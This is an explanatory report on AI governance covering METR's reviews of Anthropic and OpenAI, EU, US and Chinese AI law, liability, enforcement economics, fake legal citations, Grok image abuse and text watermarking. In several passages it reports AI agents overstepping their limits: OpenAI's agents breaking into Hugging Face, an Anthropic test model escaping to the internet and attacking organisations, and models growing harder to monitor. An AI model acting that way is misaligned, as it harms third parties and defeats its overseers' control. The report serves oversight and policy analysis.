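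Better measurement may not settle such questions. METR also estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, whatever the cause. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's report concerns a different quantity, but these ranges give an idea of how uncertain such estimates are. When the evidence falls on both sides of a threshold, the company has to decide whether to act as though it has crossed it. A framework could settle that in advance, as OpenAI's new rule does for unresolved alerts.

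On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, so readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a respectable reason when the risk being assessed is faster AI progress.

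The terms vary between reviews. METR (2026) also assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the July incident at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

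| Subject of METR's review | Access | The company's control over it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | 10 working days with the model; a questionnaire, an interview and 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic | Anthropic could edit the summary |
| Misalignment section of the August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report and nothing else | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
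| Speed of progress at Anthropic | Eleven weeks at the company, about 15 interviews, internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and did |
| July incident at OpenAI | Six days at the company, about 1,300 records of agents' work | OpenAI set the dates to be covered and could redact non-public information |

METR's study of the incident did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. METR could therefore examine what the agents did, but not why staff had let the tests continue.

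METR took no payment from OpenAI for that study, or from Anthropic for the eleven-week assessment. It did accept free use of the companies' models, which it valued at about $400,000 for the OpenAI study. It also depends on companies for access. The outside researchers at OpenAI wrote that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders after an incident. This influenced some of their wording and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. A reviewer with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

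Most companies with frameworks have had no public review of their adherence as detailed as METR's work at Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it was a pilot study of what the companies' own AI agents might do internally. According to The Decoder, the report documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour. METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least check the company's investigation.

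### What a deployer can do

A hospital that uses AI to draft messages can't retrain the model and probably can't persuade the supplier to let it inspect the tests. It has most influence before it signs a contract, when it can ask how the system performed on messages like its own, how soon the supplier would report an incident and whether the hospital can turn off drafting without the supplier's help. A single clinic has little bargaining power, but it can buy another product or wait until larger hospitals have tried this one.

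The contract should also require notice when the model changes. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes. An organisation whose staff used ChatGPT could have tested it on Wednesday and been using a noticeably different model by Friday. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates, but a hospital would still need to repeat its tests after each one.

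Staff rules can set out which tasks the system may do, which patient data it may see and which actions need a person's approval. They should also tell people where to report mistakes. A physician who corrects a wrong dose in a draft protects one patient, but reporting the error also lets the hospital look for it in other drafts. OpenAI had this problem on a larger scale in May, when a team saw something important but the leaders of incident response did not learn of it.

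Training is a common remedy but a weak one, since even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse when some of the advice was wrong.

When something goes wrong, the hospital will need records. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose that developers and deployers keep logs of what an agent did, documentation of the system and information about its tools, and give them to investigators on request. Their method borrows from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes. They divide the causes into system factors, such as training and design; contextual factors, such as missing information or a malicious instruction hidden in an email; and cognitive errors, in which the agent misunderstands or overlooks something.

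A draft could include a daily dose of methotrexate for any of three reasons. The model might have learned something false about the drug in training, which is a problem for its provider. The patient's medication list might have failed to load, in which case the records company has to repair the connection. Or the model might have received the list and misread it, and the hospital might then decide to stop using it for questions about medicines. The draft would look the same in all three cases, so an investigator needs to know what information the model received and, if the system records it, how the model reasoned.

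Logs like these contain patients' messages, so the hospital has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them. If the system is an agent that can take actions, the hospital should store the log where the agent cannot change it. It also has to decide who will read the log before anyone gets hurt. By August, OpenAI could use its records to reconstruct the agents' behaviour in detail, but in June the same activity had not led anyone to stop a test.

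## What does the law require?

A company can drop a voluntary measure when it becomes inconvenient, but a law can make the measure mandatory. Some legal duties, such as assessing whom an AI system could harm, apply before anyone uses it. Others, such as assigning a competent person to oversee the system, apply while it is running. Companies may also have to report incidents, and courts can make them pay for harm.

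The European Union's AI Act imposes duties to assess, oversee and report, but it leaves compensation to other laws. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if someone uses their system's output in the EU, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its strictest duties for AI systems apply to those it classifies as high-risk. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs and credit scoring that could prevent someone from getting a loan.

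### Which European rules apply today

The Act's rules for hiring apply from December 2, 2027. Some press reports give August 2026, because the Act's original timetable, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, set August 2, 2026 as the general starting date. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, a list at the end of the Act that includes hiring. Other press reports give the December 2027 date for one duty on deployers, an assessment of the system's effects on people's rights.

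The National Law Review names employment and credit assessment among the postponed uses. The human oversight rules, the deployer's duties and the rights assessment all start on the new date. The EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules in the AI Act | Starting date | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring; support for staff's AI literacy | February 2, 2025 | Yes |
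| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 (fines from August 2, 2026) | Yes |
| Transparency and labelling | August 2, 2026 | Yes |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring and credit | December 2, 2027 | No |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | August 2, 2028 | No |

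A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. If one copy is sold before the rules start, later copies of the same system are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The exemption may not last long for generative products, whose suppliers often replace the underlying model, but the amendment does not settle whether replacing the model counts as a significant change.

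A European hospital's message assistant might not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III includes the triage of emergency patients but not the drafting of replies, and the Act's rules for products would generally make the assistant high-risk only if it were a medical device that needed an outside assessment.

### Duties before use

Since December 2, 2026, providers have been banned from selling AI systems in the EU whose purpose is to make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably get it to produce such material and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble gives data cleaning, refusal training, classifiers and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they are state of the art and demonstrably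 prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Regulators and courts must therefore decide how often safeguards may fail and still be adequate.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Providers must document how they built and tested a model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", must also test them with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

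A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter requires the kind of safety framework that many large developers already had. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act and must show in another way that it meets them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

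The July amendment describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". A provider that follows one is not legally presumed to comply with the Act, although it can rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which campaign groups and researchers object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

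In the United States, California and New York have laws for the largest AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, requires these developers to publish a safety framework and to release a report with each new frontier model. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. Each violation can cost a company up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. Neither law requires the state to approve a model before release.

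Congress had passed no law equivalent to California's by December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Such an order cannot repeal a state law, so California's stays binding unless Congress or a court overrides it. The federal government can still intervene in individual cases, as it did in June 2026 when it barred people who were not US citizens from using Claude Fable 5.

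China requires more before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider has to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published thresholds for these assessments. A model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

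Those figures are a maximum miss rate and a maximum false alarm rate, and neither the AI Act nor California's law sets such limits. The list of risks gives a prominent place to political content, so meeting the limits does not make a Chinese model safer in every respect, and a model could pass and still draft text containing a wrong dose.

Some deployers in the EU will also have to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. Under Article 27, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces, this duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page gives banks and insurers as examples of this last group.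 A private employer that uses AI to screen job applicants usually does not have to carry out this assessment, although it has the other duties of a high-risk deployer.

The assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system and how often, whom it could affect and what harm could result. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. Deployers can reuse parts of any existing data protection assessment. They must send the results to the authority but do not need its approval. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until January 15, 2027.

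### Duties during use

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five abilities that providers must give reviewers. The table adds an example of each for a loan officer.

| The reviewer must be able to | Example for a loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly | Knowing that it misjudges self-employed applicants |
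| Stay aware of automation bias | Recognising the temptation to sign a well-written refusal |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing what chance of default "high risk" means |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Granting a loan that the draft refuses |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halting the drafts when refusals suddenly double |

Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not require a person to approve every output, so monitoring with a stop button could be enough for some systems. It also does not require reviewers to catch any particular share of errors.

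Awareness of automation bias is the weakest item, since wrong advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. Crick cites Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green argued that these policies often rely on people for tasks that, according to the evidence, people cannot do reliably, and may give false reassurance about a flawed system.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although they could still make the same mistake. The law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement.

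The deployer must appoint reviewers who have competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The article does not mention time, but a bank that gave an officer 15 seconds to review each application would struggle to argue that it had provided support.

The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authority and stop using it. It must keep any system logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

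Until December 2027, a lighter rule on training applies, which requires providers and deployers of all AI systems to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The original Act required them to try to ensure "a sufficient level" of literacy, but since the July amendment they do not have to guarantee any specific level.

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Since February 2026, its data protection law has allowed organisations to automate most decisions that significantly affect someone, if they tell that person and let them comment, contest the result and ask for human intervention. These safeguards apply only when no person has been meaningfully involved in the decision. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

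Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed much more in September 2026. Crick quotes its conclusion that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee thinks reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one shaped by the system. It recommended an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body. Developers would have to submit powerful models for evaluation, and the UK AI Security Institute would gain legal powers. The committee also wants to ban very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those that could escape human control. The government does not have to accept any of these recommendations.

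### Duties to report

Under the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a credit system that discriminated against applicants could cause one even if nobody was injured.

The Code of Practice bases reporting deadlines for the most capable general-purpose models on the type of harm. Providers that signed the safety chapter have two days to make a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. In California, large developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's deadline will be 72 hours. Chinese providers that discover illegal content must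 stop producing it, correct the model and report the matter.

A short reporting deadline does little if the legal definition excludes the incident. In California, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so that part of the definition would not have covered the break-in.

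The AI Act has a different gap, because it does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is therefore doubtful whether OpenAI had to report what an unreleased research model did. Uuk reports that the Commission has nevertheless asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since.

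### Liability after harm

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law, and the new rules cover products that reach the market after that date. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

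If a patient at a European hospital takes methotrexate daily because an AI-drafted reply contained the wrong instructions, the patient could claim against the company that sold the software, and perhaps against the model's provider as the maker of a faulty component. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence and, if the company refuses, presume that the product was defective. Logs can therefore also serve as evidence in court.

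Under the directive, the software company could not reduce its liability to the patient by arguing that someone else's mistake contributed to the harm, such as a physician's failure to catch the error. The physician or hospital might also be liable for negligence under national law, and a hospital that had substantially modified the software could count as its manufacturer.

American courts have considered whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided whether the design caused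 the boy's death.

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide and that OpenAI designed the chatbot defectively. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had misused the product. Causation is likely to be a central dispute in such cases, because a person in distress usually has other troubles that a defendant can cite as causes.

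### A lender that drafts credit decisions

Suppose a bank in Ireland buys software to help with consumer loans. The software passes the customer's application to a generative model, which assesses it and drafts a decision with reasons. A credit officer reads and signs each decision.

The software is a high-risk system because it is meant to evaluate people's creditworthiness, and the officer's signature does not change that. It might not be high-risk if the officer decided first and the model only turned the decision into a polite letter. The Act exempts some systems that do minor tasks and pose no significant risk, but their providers have to register them and document why the systems qualify.

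| Who | What they owe | From |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the model | Information for companies that build on it; for the most capable models, also testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Now |
| Software company | Testing, technical documentation, instructions and a design that lets officers oversee the system | December 2, 2027 |
| Bank | Support for staff's AI literacy; compliance with data protection and consumer credit law | Now |
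| Bank | A rights assessment; competent officers with authority; monitoring, logs and notice to applicants | December 2, 2027 |

The credit officer has no separate duty under the AI Act, because the bank is responsible for appointing officers who can do the job. The bank can meet its monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that already apply to it under EU financial services law.

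Applicants get some of their rights before December 2027. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose national rules were due to apply from November 20, 2026, gives them a right to human intervention whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing. They can ask for an explanation, give their own view and request a review, even if an officer signed the original decision.

If the bank had instead built the tool itself on a general chatbot, it would have become the provider of a high-risk system and taken on the software company's duties as well. The chatbot's supplier would normally have to help with documents and technical access, but that rule does not apply if the supplier clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The bank should therefore check the supplier's terms before it starts building.

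The new high-risk duties also depend on the date of sale. If the software company puts its product on the market before December 2, 2027 and does not significantly change the design, neither it nor the bank will have them. An applicant in 2028 could therefore have fewer rights at this bank than at a competitor with newer software.

The July amendment allows the bank to process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, to look for bias across many drafts if this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. The amendment does not require the bank to look for bias.

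Finally, the model might invent a missed payment, and the officer might sign the refusal without checking it. The Product Liability Directive would not help the applicant, because it does not cover purely financial loss. The applicant could use data protection law to have the false record corrected and to claim compensation, but would first have to find out that the bank had relied on it.

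## Do legal duties change what companies do?

Meeting a legal duty costs money, and a company that ignores one may get away with it. A simple model of deterrence treats the decision as a calculation, in which a company complies if

C < p × F + R

Here C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that an authority detects and punishes a breach, F is the penalty, and R is the loss of reputation the company expects if it doesn't comply. The model assumes that the company knows the law and cares only about money. But some managers obey a law because it is the law, and others have never heard of it. The model still explains why a large fine can have little effect, since p may be tiny.

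### The price of ignoring New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, applies to employers that rely heavily on software to score or screen job candidates, whether or not it is generative AI. They must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use it. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, puts the fines at $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. A single violation lasting all year could therefore cost between $182,500 and $547,500. The total could be higher, because the law does not specify whether each system, applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation.

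Suppose an audit costs $20,000, the employer expects no loss of reputation and, as the table assumes, a violation lasts all year. At the highest fine, the audit is worth buying if the chance of a penalty is above about 3.7%. That chance depends on how many employers the city inspects (the table assumes 5% a year) and how many violations its inspectors notice. The city checked 32 published audits and found one problem. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller's office found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

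| Assumption | Chance of a fine | Expected fine | Is complying cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors notice one breach in 17; highest fine | 0.3% | $1,610 | No |
| Inspectors notice every breach; highest fine | 5% | $27,375 | Yes |
| Inspectors notice every breach; lowest fine | 5% | $9,125 | No |
| As in the second row, but publishing the audit adds $50,000 in expected legal costs | 5% | $27,375 | No |

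Better inspections could make compliance worthwhile without any change in the fines. The last row reflects a peculiarity of this law, which sets no limit on how biased the software may be. A rejected candidate's lawyer can still use a published audit in a discrimination case, which can cost the employer far more than the city's fines. An employer with a bad result may therefore be safer not publishing it. Withholding the audit also poses little risk to the employer's reputation, because outsiders can rarely tell whether it has broken the law.

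### 18 audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for the required audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the research team had found audits from 18 of 391 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

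The study counted employers that visibly complied, but its figures do not show that the others broke the law. The law covers software only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of this, so two could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An employer with no visible audit report might also use no such software, or might have put the report where nobody could find it. The study also took place within five months of the law's start and covered employers that tend to hire Cornell graduates.

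Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using its hiring software for jobs in New York but still used it elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also describes employers that avoided such tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. The city's fines alone would not explain that, so these employers may have overestimated the chance of a penalty or worried about lawsuits. The law clearly affected what they did, but it may or may not have made their hiring fairer, since people also discriminate.

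Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios in the Cornell sample were below that level. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. *Null Compliance* cannot prove that employers hid bad results, but the pattern is what one would expect if they had.

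In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find by November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500 list of the largest American companies. Many audits lacked information about some applicants' sex or race, which could hide a low ratio. In the example above, suppose another 20 women had not stated their sex and five of them advanced. The women's true rate would be 45 out of 120, or 37.5%, and their ratio would be 0.75 instead of 0.8. Some audits also used test data instead of real hiring records. An employer could therefore publish everything the law required and still know little about how its software treated women.

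### Few complaints and few inspections

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law largely by responding to complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner told a City Council committee that it had not received many (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources when the law passed, and would keep to an "education-first approach".

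A lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. Candidates often don't know that software has screened them, and those who do may not know that the law applies. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's 311 helpline to ask about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. In their review, published in December 2025, they called enforcement "ineffective". The review provides better evidence about p than the Cornell study, because the staff could examine how the department worked and repeat its checks. The review does not show how many employers broke the law, because the 32 audits the staff re-examined came from employers that had at least published something.

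The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department now has more money and staff, a research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement. The firm advises employers to list their automated hiring tools. If many more audits now appear while the law and the fines stay the same, that would be good evidence that enforcement was what had been missing, especially if employers elsewhere do not make similar changes.

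### Invented court cases

Lawyers who use generative AI are checked more closely, because the lawyer on the other side gains by finding a mistake. Chatbots sometimes invent court cases that look real, and lawyers have a duty to check what they file. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) describes a costs order that an expert called the highest of its kind in Canada.

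Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and some in which the court only suspected this. It held 212 cases in July 2025 (Jones, 2025, in a mailing-list post also titled *AI Hallucination Cases*) and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

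The eleven-fold rise does not show that sanctions fail to deter, because it could also reflect how the cases were collected and wider use of AI. Charlotin started the database only in April 2025 and has since added cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. With more AI-assisted filings, the number of invented cases can rise even if each user becomes more careful.

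The number of cases Charlotin logged began to fall in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 in the fourth quarter with more than five weeks left. The raw count fell by 19% between the first and third quarters. If the number of AI-assisted filings grew by a fifth over the same period, cases per AI-assisted filing fell by about a third. Nobody has measured that growth for court filings as a whole, and the survey of summer associates is a poor guide to it because most of the cases involve people who represent themselves.

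Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. Sanctions may also have persuaded lawyers to check their citations, and judges may write about these errors less often because they are no longer surprising. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would help show whether sanctions matter. Both groups have better models, but only lawyers risk professional discipline, so a much steeper fall among lawyers would suggest that sanctions have an effect. This evidence wouldn't be conclusive, since lawyers can also afford better tools.

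Court decisions record only the errors that judges noticed and chose to mention. Sobel, Liu and Park looked for invalid citations in millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). One reason they give is that people also make citation errors. Invented cases may be hard to pick out among the typing errors that lawyers have always made. The data end before the 2026 decline, so they cannot help explain it.

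### Sexualised images made with Grok

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women and some children to show them in bikinis or underwear. On January 9, X limited image generation through Grok's account on the network to paying subscribers. On January 14, it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such images where they are illegal.

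Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had already opened a formal investigation on January 12, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. California's attorney general announced an investigation on the day of X's second change, and the European Commission opened one on January 26. X changed its safeguards before any of these authorities had fined it over the images.

In the deterrence model, p was close to one because anyone could see the images on X. The company also faced public anger and the loss of entire national markets. All these pressures came within two weeks, so the timing cannot show how much the law contributed. The country-by-country blocking is stronger evidence of the law's effect, because legal liability is often limited to one country in a way that public anger isn't. The blocking doesn't show that the safeguards worked, and journalists could still get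 sexualised images of real people from Grok afterwards.

### The Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It first used its powers to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Office sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. The requests concerned the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and attacks on three organisations by an Anthropic model that had reached the internet during testing. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI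 Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

In November, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked the two companies for more information about the incidents, the changes they had made, and reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc's summary of a Bloomberg report. Officially, it said only that it was still assessing the replies.

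An investigation might fail because of the AI Act's research exemption. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the companies could still have breached their duty to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research.

The Commission can then evaluate a model, fine its provider up to 3% of yearly sales or have the model removed from the market. For a company with sales of $20 billion, the largest fine would be $600 million. If a safeguard cost $20 million, a one-in-30 chance of that fine would justify the expense. But if complying meant holding back a model that would earn $1 billion, the fine would be cheaper even if it were certain. Removal would be a more serious threat to that company, provided it believed the Commission would carry it out.

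The open letter that Uuk summarises asks the EU to be ready to use every one of these steps. It also objects to relying on providers' own declarations for the strictest duties. This objection fits the deterrence model, because if nobody can check the test results that a provider reports, p is low for the breaches that matter most. Even an accurate declaration can leave out something important, as Anthropic's August risk report did. However, regulators have few people who can run such tests, and a written declaration at least gives them something to check after an incident.

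These requests are not yet evidence that enforcement has made a model safer. In August, before the October requests, OpenAI announced its new rules for pausing tests. The AI Office had already gained its powers, but there had also been a very public failure, and either could have been the reason.

### Paperwork or anticipation

Sceptics argue that such laws mainly produce paperwork, and New York's experience supports this view. None of the audits in the Cornell sample included enough explanation to help a candidate decide whether to apply, and an employer could publish a poor result and change nothing. Similarly, the EU's code of practice requires safety frameworks that many developers already had. A company can satisfy a duty to write a document without lowering its classifier's miss rate or giving its reviewers more time.

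The opposing argument is that companies acted early because they expected laws or lawsuits. If so, a law can change what companies do before it takes effect, and finding that they already had the required safeguards is not evidence that the law had no influence. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, before California's law or the EU's code existed but two years after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. But both companies also had customers to reassure and employees who worried about safety, so the dates are consistent with several explanations.

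The argument that companies add safeguards in anticipation of laws is harder to test, because almost any safeguard comes before some law. Comparing places can help, since an employer that drops its hiring software only in New York, or a network that blocks images only where they are illegal, is probably responding to the law. Internal records would be better evidence, and lawsuits sometimes make them public. If a company's emails show that engineers asked for a safeguard for months and managers approved it the week a lawyer warned them about liability, the warning was fairly clearly the reason.

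To test whether a law only produces paperwork, researchers would need to measure safeguards instead of documents. They could run the same attacks on models from companies just above and just below the law's size threshold, before and after it takes effect. If only the covered companies' safeguards missed fewer attacks afterward, the law would have done more than produce reports. But few companies build the most capable models, so the comparison might include only a handful of cases.

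The EU accidentally created another test when it postponed its high-risk rules at the last minute. Some banks and employers had presumably begun to train reviewers and check their software for the original date. If they stopped when the deadline moved, they had probably been doing the work because of the approaching law. Firms that carried on at the same pace either had other reasons or thought it cheaper to finish. Researchers could investigate this by comparing these firms' budgets, staffing and error rates before and after the postponement, ideally alongside the same figures for similar firms that the rules don't cover.

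## Does labelling AI-made content work?

Outsiders can test labelling more easily than most duties in the AI Act. They can make a picture with an AI tool, post it on a social network and see whether a label appears. The label is often missing, although some platforms have improved since 2025.

A mark is a signal that software can read, hidden in the content or attached to the file. A label is a notice that people can see, such as "AI-generated" under a photograph. Typically, the company behind the AI tool adds the mark, a social network reads it and shows the label, and the reader decides how to interpret the picture. Each step depends on the one before, unlike the layers in defence in depth, so a single failure usually means that no label appears.

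### A watermark in text

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing at random among the likely candidates. A statistical watermark influences that choice. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes one common method, in which the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest, then slightly raises the odds of the favoured ones. The division changes at every step, so readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can reconstruct it and count the favoured tokens.

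Suppose the key favours half the vocabulary at each step and each word is one token. Someone writing 200 words without the key will use about 100 favoured words. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. Only about 1% of unmarked texts will reach 117, so a provider that accepts a 1% false alarm rate can set its threshold there. The table shows what happens if the watermark raises the share of favoured words to 60%.

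| Text | Threshold | Average count in marked texts | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 34 | 30 | 16% |
| 200 words | 117 | 120 | 69% |
| 200 words, half of them later replaced by a person | 117 | 110 | 18% |
| 400 words | 224 | 240 | 95% |

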